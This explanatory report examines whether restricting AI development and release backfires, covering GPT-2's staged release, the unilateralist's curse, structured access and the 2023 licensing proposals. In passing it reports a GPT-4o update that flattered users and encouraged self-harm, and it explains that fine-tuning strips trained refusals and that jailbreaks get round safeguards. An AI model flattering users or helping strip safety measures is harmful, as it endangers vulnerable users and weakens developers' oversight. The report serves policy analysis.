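# Whether restricting AI research and development backfires, and who should have access to powerful models

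## What is restricted, and what the dispute is about

Governments and AI companies restrict who may build the most capable AI models and who may use them. The restrictions include laws on training, export controls on chips, and companies' decisions to keep a model to themselves or share it with a few partners. Supporters see them as a safeguard against misuse, such as by people who want help breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Critics think many of the restrictions concentrate power in a few firms, and some expect them to make the danger worse. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a 2023 interview that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, and he attributed the demand for it to a "superiority complex" among companies that trusted only themselves.

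The dispute continues. In July 2026, 35 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, signed an open letter warning Washington not to over-restrict open source software, according to Tech Policy Press. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the release of powerful models, gives more weight to the opposite worry and argues that developers who cannot release a model safely should not release it at all. How far these positions conflict depends on what someone proposes to restrict, and therefore on how a model is made.

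### Training, weights and safeguards

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after errors to improve the output slightly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes a first stage, pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

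The finished weights, by contrast, are data that a computer can copy. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data, the staff or most of the chips used to make it.

A second stage, post-training, turns the raw model into something useful. Developers reward the answers people prefer and train the model to refuse certain requests. Much of this work is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pre-training. A hospital can use it to make a model write better medical notes, but someone else can use it to train the same model to stop refusing requests.

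Trained refusals are a safeguard built into a model's weights. Developers also add filters that scan requests and answers for harmful content, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. These run on the developer's servers, so a person who runs the weights on their own machine can leave them out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. They count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that it became dramatically easier and more popular in 2026.

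Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, because the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It seems to work best for whole fields of science, such as those related to biological weapons, although one attempt on an OpenAI model had little effect. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an *MIT Technology Review* article, a recent preprint found no current method that withstands every kind of tampering.

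A model on a company's servers is still not secure. Users can word a request to get around its refusals (a "jailbreak"), and Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks still succeed at a high rate. But once the developer notices an attack, it can do more about it than if users ran the model on their own computers.

### From a company's servers to a public download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, with Google's Flamingo at the closed end and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among the models that anyone can download. The developer gives up some control over the model with each step towards openness.

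| Level of access | Example | What the developer can still monitor | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company only | Flamingo | All use | Everything |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos 5 | Partners' requests, within the terms of the contract | Safeguards, model version, any partner's access |
| Public app or programming interface | Claude 4 | Requests and answers, account by account | Safeguards, model version, any user's account |
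| Fine-tuning through the programming interface | GPT-5 | The customer's training examples and later requests | The altered copy as well, since it stays on the developer's servers |
| Downloadable weights | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Use on its own servers, and little else | Future versions only |

The first four rows list closed models, and the last lists open-weight models. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses that term only when the training data and code are also available. The distinction matters little for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and alter a model.

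Two OpenAI releases illustrate the last row. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the previous version back. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that this works only if the people running the model adopt it. Websites that host downloads can delete a dangerous model, which probably deters casual users but does not remove the copies people have already saved.

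Control over a hosted model also lets the developer relax a restriction that proves too strict. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to the earlier Fable 5 that substantially reduced how many harmless biology requests its safeguards blocked. A developer can also offer the same model to different users with different safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, for selected partners, and Claude Fable 5, for the public, are identical apart from their safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

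"Controlled access" covers any arrangement in which the holder of a model decides who may use it, for what, and under what monitoring, and it can extend beyond a short list of partners. OpenAI's programme for security specialists, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks applicants' identities and gives those who pass a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who can use them. OpenAI still restricts some requests from verified users.

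The power to withdraw a model can also hinder research. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observed in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that companies often retire older closed models, after which nobody can reproduce the research that relied on them. Downloadable weights also let outsiders examine a model's internals, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it on confidential data without sharing that data.

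Keeping a model closed does not keep its abilities rare for long, either. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026, and by October *Media Monitor* put the gap at a few months. If that is right, withholding a model mostly gives defenders a period in which they have a capability and attackers have nothing comparable. Companies also move between open and closed releases. OpenAI went from GPT-2, which it eventually opened, to the closed GPT-3 and back to open weights with gpt-oss. Of the 96 models that the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) tracks, 51% are open in some form.

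Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Four things to restrict

Governments and companies can each restrict computing power, training, the release of model weights, and the use of models.

Computing power is the earliest point in the development process where restrictions can apply. A government can ban the sale of advanced chips to another country, and a company that rents out data centres can turn customers away. These limits affect pre-training most, because it needs the most chips. They have less effect on distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this successfully with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier,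 because it needs an existing teacher, but it can spread a closed model's abilities to developers who never see its weights.

A development limit is a rule on training or building a model. A government might require a licence or a safety plan, or order a pause. It may apply the rule only to models whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold. A company can also impose a development limit on itself by postponing a training run.

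Developers usually decide whether to release a model's weights, though a legislature could forbid release or attach conditions. Restrictions on use are the most familiar kind. Laws against fraud and hacking apply whatever tool the offender uses, and companies write terms of service, screen requests and close accounts. A government can also tell a company which customers it may serve.

Limits on development differ from limits on use, but limits on release don't fit neatly into either category. A ban on publishing weights leaves the original developer free to train any model, while restricting research at a university group that builds on other people's weights. This may be why people who say they oppose regulating "research and development" often have open models in mind.

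Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, treat development and release together and oppose regulating either. They would rather act against misuse directly, such as by cracking down on platforms that spread fake intimate images of real people. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) raises a similar concern, that any measure against misuse also hampers some legitimate use, but finds restrictions on capabilities increasingly warranted as the possible harm grows and as misuse becomes harder to defend against at a later stage. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as capability rises, from anonymous use of deliberately limited models to use of frontier models by vetted organisations. It also warns against locking down systems that pose little risk.

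### Three claims that people run together

LeCun's remark contains two separate complaints, and the usual reply to it makes a third claim.

- Restriction defeats its own purpose.
- Restriction expresses an unjustified sense of superiority in the people who impose it.
- Controlled access to powerful models prevents serious harm.

The first and third are claims about effects, and they contradict each other only if they concern the same restriction and the same harm. Someone could believe that limiting training would give less careful developers abroad the lead, and also that a finished model with strong hacking ability should go first to people who repair software. These beliefs are consistent because the feared damage comes from some developers stopping while others continue, and controlled access does not require anyone to stop. A person might also want governments to slow training but distrust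 a company that chooses its own privileged users.

The complaint about superiority is a serious one, and it concerns motives and who has the standing to decide for others. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a *Journal of Democracy* essay, makes a version of it by asking why the top AI companies are trying to stop a revolution that would empower the public. But evidence about motives cannot settle what effect a restriction had, because an access programme might prevent attacks or prevent none, whether the company running it is arrogant or humble.

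### A strict test for "counterproductive"

In political argument, "counterproductive" often means little more than "bad", but this report needs a stricter sense. Albert Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), quoted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*, separates three standard objections to reform: that it makes the problem worse (perversity), that it changes nothing (futility), and that it endangers something valuable (jeopardy). Only the first is a claim that a measure is counterproductive in the stricter sense.

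A restriction is counterproductive, or backfires, if more of the harm it targets occurs with it than would have occurred without it. If the amount is the same, the restriction is ineffective. If the amount is lower, the restriction works, though its drawbacks may still outweigh its benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers would break into 100 hospitals without some rule. If they break into 100 anyway, the rule is ineffective. If they break into 90 but the rule also holds back valuable medical research, it may do more harm than good overall. It backfires only if they break into more than 100.

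Hillman's *The Rhetoric of Legal Backfire* (2002) gives reasons for insisting on the distinction. It discusses American law, where critics claim, for example, that the Endangered Species Act hurts endangered species. The Act stops some landowners from developing their land, but its supporters can answer that saving species is worth that cost. They can't give that answer to the backfire claim, which is that owners who expect restrictions destroy the habitat before the protection begins. They can only dispute the facts. Hillman thinks this makes backfire claims attractive to a law's opponents. He examined three prominent examples and found them seriously deficient, though he accepts that real backfires may happen and suspects that the US embargo of Cuba is one. His findings don't directly concern AI, but they do suggest asking for evidence that a rule increased the harm it was meant to prevent,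 not only that it was expensive or clumsy.

By this standard, some common arguments against restriction are not backfire arguments. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that developers should normally be free to publish powerful open models, and that governments should step in only if the danger is unacceptable and no milder measure would lower it enough. This argument is about the downsides of restriction and the burden of proof, and it could be right even if every existing restriction lowered the risk a little.

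Arguments from marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible, need the same care. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a RAND experiment in which groups with open language models did no better at developing bioweapons in a simulation than groups with only the internet. If a model adds no danger, restricting it is ineffective. To show that the restriction is counterproductive, a critic must also show how it increases the danger, perhaps by depriving defenders of a tool that attackers have anyway. The experiment also predates 2025, when several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up.

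The hardest part of the test is H₀, because nobody observes the world without the restriction. Comparing the years before and after tells us rather little when models everywhere are improving: attacks might increase after a good rule and fall after a useless one. The same difficulty faces supporters who credit a restriction with preventing a disaster. The available evidence is mostly indirect, such as how soon a rival released something similar and whether defenders made use of the time. For any particular restriction, these are the questions to ask:

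1. Did it limit computing power, training, the release of weights, or use?
2. Who imposed it, and whom did it shut out?
3. How far did it reduce the harm it targeted?
4. What did it cost, and who bore the cost?
5. Did the harm that its critics predicted occur, and would that harm have occurred anyway?

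## GPT-2, held back in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. With 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2 is small by today's standards. By November 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, was running a model eighteen times that size on a laptop. The case is still useful because it is complete. OpenAI withheld the model, other people copied it, and OpenAI then released it, all within nine months.

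OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue an opening sentence in the same style for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data, and published only a technical paper, some code for generating text, and a version about a twelfth of the full size.

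OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could build their own copy. Its stated aim was to limit who could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models.

### Staged release and the Cornell survey

In May OpenAI adopted a "staged release", publishing successively larger versions and watching how people used each. It gave outside partners early access to the largest ones. Four research institutions studied the full model before its public release, and one of them, Cornell University, tested how believable people found its text.

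| Month in 2019 | Largest version published by OpenAI | Credibility score in Cornell's survey, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | none reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from models of different sizes. Each step in the table from May onwards roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first doubling raised the credibility rating by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to release the full model, which it did on 5 November.

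This was an early use of marginal risk. OpenAI compared each version only with the one it had just published, so it could miss small increases in risk that added up over several releases. The survey also measured whether people believed a given text, but much of OpenAI's original worry was about volume, since a spammer who sends a million messages doesn't need each one to be very convincing.

An earlier Cornell survey was less reassuring. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had a person generate samples and select some of them, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In one group of readers, 72% judged the resulting articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious.

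The other partners looked at particular dangers. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its output after fine-tuning.

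GPT-2's text proved hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. The gap matters because people wrote most of the text online. If machines wrote 1% of a million posts, a detector that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time on both kinds would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones.

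### What researchers objected to

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, described the reaction the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He reported that academics in the field were mostly hostile. They saw the model as a larger version of something OpenAI had already published, and suspected that the secrecy was a way of getting attention. Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, since showing that something can be done is often the hard part. He was undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model.

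Howard's more damaging point was that the restriction would do little to stop a well-funded attacker. He worked out that anyone could train a copy in a month on ten rented servers for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay this, but small organisations that wanted to study or counter the technology often could not. Still, Howard expected a copy to take at least a couple of months, and he valued the delay. He compared it to computer security, where a person who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details.

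Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that OpenAI should release GPT-2. Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Restricting access may be the only defence against destructive technologies, but deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Few people now assume that a photograph is genuine, because Photoshop is so well known. Zhang also feared that other labs would copy OpenAI's secrecy, ending the open culture behind the field's rapid progress.

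The Photoshop comparison works better for forged news than for spam or abuse, which can do damage even when nobody is fooled. The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which questioned the assumption that access to AI is good in itself. The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

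The Next Web criticised OpenAI for emailing journalists a mix of GPT-2 news and general worries about releasing AI models. It also blamed reporters for headlines that left the public thinking GPT-2 itself was too dangerous to release. In 2026 LeCun was still complaining that Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the announcement and now runs Anthropic, had been exaggerating AI's dangers since GPT-2.

### The students' copy, and what the delay bought

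In late August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Howard's estimate was therefore a good one. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. On most tests their model predicted unseen text about as well as the original.

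They argued for publishing because if two novices could do this, many other people could too. They added that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text, so defenders needed one. By 2024 the cost had fallen so far that a former AI director at Tesla reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to 3dtested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

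OpenAI's restriction therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, then held back only the original for the last ten weeks or so. Meanwhile, OpenAI released a large set of GPT-2's outputs, which let researchers work on detection without the model itself, and drew up a legal agreement for sharing unreleased models. Some other developers followed OpenAI's example of withholding models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided against releasing a large version of GPT-2, and Grover's developers at first held back their biggest models.

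It is much less clear that the delay prevented any harm. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already public, though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Its partners did not produce a reliable detector. If people had little interest in misusing GPT-2, withholding it for six months would have prevented little harm.

Withholding GPT-2 did not backfire in the strict sense, since nothing suggests that it led to more misuse than publishing everything in February would have. It looks worse compared with saying nothing at all, because OpenAI's announcement showed what was possible and roughly how to do it, and Gokaslan and Cohen gave OpenAI's refusal to publish as their reason for building a copy.

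In *Import AI 375*, Jack Clark (2024) looked back on the "very confident claims" he and his OpenAI colleagues had made. His main regret was about timing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he warned that people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when, which becomes a serious problem once they use future risks to justify present policy. Clark had been an early supporter of government regulation of large training runs, but he now urged caution because governments seldom give up powers they acquire. He still backed one 2019 recommendation, that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects more systematically.

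### The unilateralist's curse

By August 2019 more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, but none had yet published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, who also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, found it weaker than the original and still decided against releasing it. He explained in *Addendum* that someone might use even an imperfect copy as a shortcut to a better one. But withholding these copies stopped mattering once one team decided to publish a full-size model.

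*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) had described the general problem three years earlier. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

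Suppose ten developers have the same model, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each judges independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all ten avoid this mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases the model. With twenty developers the chance is 64%, and with fifty it is 92%.

In general, if each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is

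P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In this model, each actor's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error, and *p* is the chance that the error is large enough to make a harmful action look beneficial. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased. As the group grows, the average of its independent estimates becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate rises further above the true value, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

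Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be slower to act alone, for example by sharing their evidence first, requiring a larger expected benefit, or going ahead only if they think most of the others able to act would agree. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference the next year.

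By the same arithmetic, requiring everyone's consent can make a group too cautious. If ten reviewers could each veto a release, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, together they would block about 40% of safe models.

The argument applies to AI only as far as its assumptions hold, and the weakest is that developers make their judgements independently. Developers who rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgements always matched, the chance that at least one of ten developers errs would fall from 40% to 5%, the same as for a single developer.

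The formula also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison reproduces it. A developer with commercial motives might release a harmful model without misjudging anything, so the true risk could be higher than the formula suggests, and appeals to humility wouldn't reduce it.

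The curse applies only to harmful actions. When an action is beneficial, having many independent actors helps, because one of them will probably go ahead even if the others are too cautious. GPT-2 is an example of the mechanism, since one team went ahead despite the restraint of several others. But it is poor evidence that the team was wrong, because OpenAI published the original model ten weeks later and had seen little misuse.

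The authors raise a historical objection themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. The authors reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse usefully offset this. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends the dissidents.

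In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) adds that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising but possibly toxic molecule should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such checks exist, especially for new technologies with a small chance of disaster, such as future AI. A model released for public download goes through no later trial. This gives some support to rules that reduce the number of developers able to release a dangerous model, because voluntary restraint doesn't stop those who don't take part.

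### Structured access

GPT-2's staged release gave OpenAI only crude control. The smaller versions were less dangerous mainly because they were worse at everything, and once someone had downloaded one, OpenAI could not control how they used it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) calls this approach selective disclosure and argues that it is poorly suited to technologies like AI. Facts can be shared one at a time, but instructions or software tend to give people either too little to use or enough to use for any purpose.

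Toby Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive replies. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, but users could find substitutes online and get the full chatbot, including its offensive replies.

Shevlane's alternative is to let people use a model without holding a copy, much as a keycard opens some rooms of a building and not others. This requires two sets of controls:

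- Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be part of the model, such as training it to refuse, or part of the procedure, such as checking a customer's identity.
- Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the first set by altering the model or building their own version of it.

OpenAI's GPT-3, which followed GPT-2 in 2020, was an early case of controlled access. Customers used it through a programming interface. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and considered sensitive ones individually. Shevlane acknowledges that the arrangement was partly commercial. Anthropic applied the same idea to a far more capable model when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

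Structured access answers Howard's complaint better than secrecy does, because a small organisation can use a hosted model without spending $50,000 to train one. Its weakness is that customers can train a copy on the model's answers. Shevlane proposed limiting the number of requests to prevent this, but distillation can work with so few examples that such limits may not achieve much. Structured access also does nothing about the unilateralist's curse, since one developer's controls lose much of their value when another publishes the weights of a similar model. In 2025 Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (recorded in Willison, 2025).

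An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model distributes less power than it seems to, because it lets everyone use the model without giving anyone a say in how others use it. Some technologies also mainly help people who already have authority. An employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance, for example, even if the software is freely available. These points are reasonable, but the first depends on outside bodies actually setting the rules. With GPT-3, OpenAI wrote the rules, decided the difficult cases and sold the access.

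## The 2023 licensing proposals and the argument that they would backfire

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a federal agency that would license and audit powerful AI models. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called the proposal the centrepiece of his testimony and argued that it wasn't ready to become law. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham supported the idea of a federal agency. Critics soon suggested that licensing would benefit OpenAI by keeping competitors out.

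### The licence and the pause

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al.) developed the idea in more detail in July 2023. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though not all of them necessarily agreed with every claim.

The 2023 proposals described two licences. A deployment licence would let a company offer a finished model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. A development licence would apply earlier, before training. To get one, a company might have to protect its weights from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of each new training run. Regulating this early has precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must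 register with the government and submit to inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted to require licences only where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder rules seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the models on sale in 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the risk. As a rough first test, they suggested looking at models trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations, perhaps more than anyone had used at the time. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

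The other proposal was quicker and blunter. In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. During the pause, developers and outside experts would agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. Fortune (2023) reported that the early signatories included Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019 and now ran an AI company called Conjecture. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but the pause never happened.

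The charge that safety rules protect the market leader does not fit the proposed pause well, because stopping work on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have given competitors such as Mostaque time to catch up with OpenAI. The charge fits a permanent licence much better.

### Why supporters wanted to act before release

Most products go on sale first, and the law deals with any harm later. Supporters of licensing thought this would fail for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because a court can't undo one and the person responsible may not care about punishment. Anderljung and colleagues aimed their proposals at models whose possible harms were too serious for later remedies to be enough.

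They also doubted that a developer could know what a model was capable of before releasing it. Users of earlier models had discovered that asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models better at solving problems. Other users kept finding ways round safeguards. Models also spread quickly. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. A rule that applied only from release would come too late if someone stole a model during testing.

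Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, given to the Senate on 25 July, described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether models could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. Models at the time could supply some of this knowledge, but unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two or three years they would supply all of it, unless developers added safeguards.

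He based this on how fast the inputs to AI development were growing. By his figures, developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these give roughly a six- to twentyfold increase each year.

Amodei wanted the law to require new models to pass safety tests at intervals during training and again before release. He didn't call this a licence, but it would work in much the same way, because a company whose model failed could not go ahead. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and said the slowdown might be necessary.

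Near the end of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about open models. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Amodei replies that a company running its own model can moderate how people use it, alter it, or cut off a user. After an uncontrolled release, he says, "It's entirely out of your hands." This loss of control is probably the best argument for controlled access, and it doesn't require believing that open models are usually harmful. Amodei himself thought the open models released by mid-2023 carried relatively limited risks, but he worried about where they were heading.

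Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing advocate of open source, agreed with him. Bengio repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question: if nuclear bombs were software, would anyone allow open-source bombs?

The extra biological safeguards that several companies added in 2025 suggest that Amodei's forecast was fairly accurate. But the companies added them without a licensing law, so this supports his view of the danger more than his remedy. In a 2026 Anthropic statement, Amodei repeated that nobody can withdraw published weights, though he opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models.

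### LeCun's objection

LeCun (2023) gave the fuller version of his argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023, in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*. He named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI and said that sharing models openly helped with both, because outside researchers could test an open model for weaknesses, and businesses and universities could build on a model they could not afford to train. He pointed to Linux and the other free software that runs the internet, and argued that American developers would improve an open model faster than adversaries could make use of it.

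LeCun was open to some rules. He supported the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies and welcomed work with regulators on testing standards. He also said closed models had a role.

A month later, LeCun told the Financial Times more bluntly that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive". He said the companies calling for regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning that they wanted to shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He expected premature regulation to reinforce the dominance of the big technology companies and stifle competition. In a Twitter post reported in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he treated control of AI by a few companies as the most dangerous outcome.

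LeCun also argued in the interview that it was too early to regulate AI. He said that the models of 2023 could not plan or reason and that nobody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He compared regulating them to regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet.

LeCun's comparison with aviation doesn't help him much. Congress passed a law to license pilots and certify aircraft in 1926, and jet airliners were still developed. Anderljung and colleagues agreed with LeCun that the models of 2023 didn't need licences, but they wanted a regulatory system ready for later ones. By 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, it was hard to argue that dangerous models were still far off.

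LeCun had a stake in the debate, since Meta's strategy relied on open models. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* complained that he had answered only the most extreme fears and ignored bias and disinformation from models already in use. But his argument about competition doesn't depend on AI being weak. If anything, control by a few companies matters more as AI becomes more capable, and Jeremy Howard had based an argument on that point in July.

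### Howard's argument, step by step

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, began with a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation* before its publication. Yo Shavit, one of the paper's authors, helped him strengthen the criticism. The argument goes like this:

1. A frontier model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that a person with full use of it will do no harm.
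2. A law that requires the model itself to be safe therefore forces developers to keep it out of people's hands. They can offer only a narrow interface, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model can do far more than people with the interface. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.
4. Anyone who wants money or power now has a reason to get the full model. Rich organisations can train their own. Others can steal one, bribe someone, or work their way into the companies and government departments in charge.
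5. Companies, governments and criminals end up with the real thing, and everyone else has the restricted version, including most of the people who might have defended against them.

Howard then considered two futures. If AI stops improving, licensing does limited damage, mostly by protecting a few companies in a valuable market. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives a small group power over everyone else, and he thought history showed that people undo such imbalances only through violence. So the danger that is supposed to justify licensing also makes its side effects worse. Unlike most complaints about regulation, this is a backfire argument in the strict sense, because Howard predicts the kind of catastrophe that licensing is meant to prevent.

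The second step doesn't follow, because a safety standard need not require a guarantee. Regulators approve drugs and aircraft that sometimes kill people, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted each model's release to depend on a risk assessment, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release.

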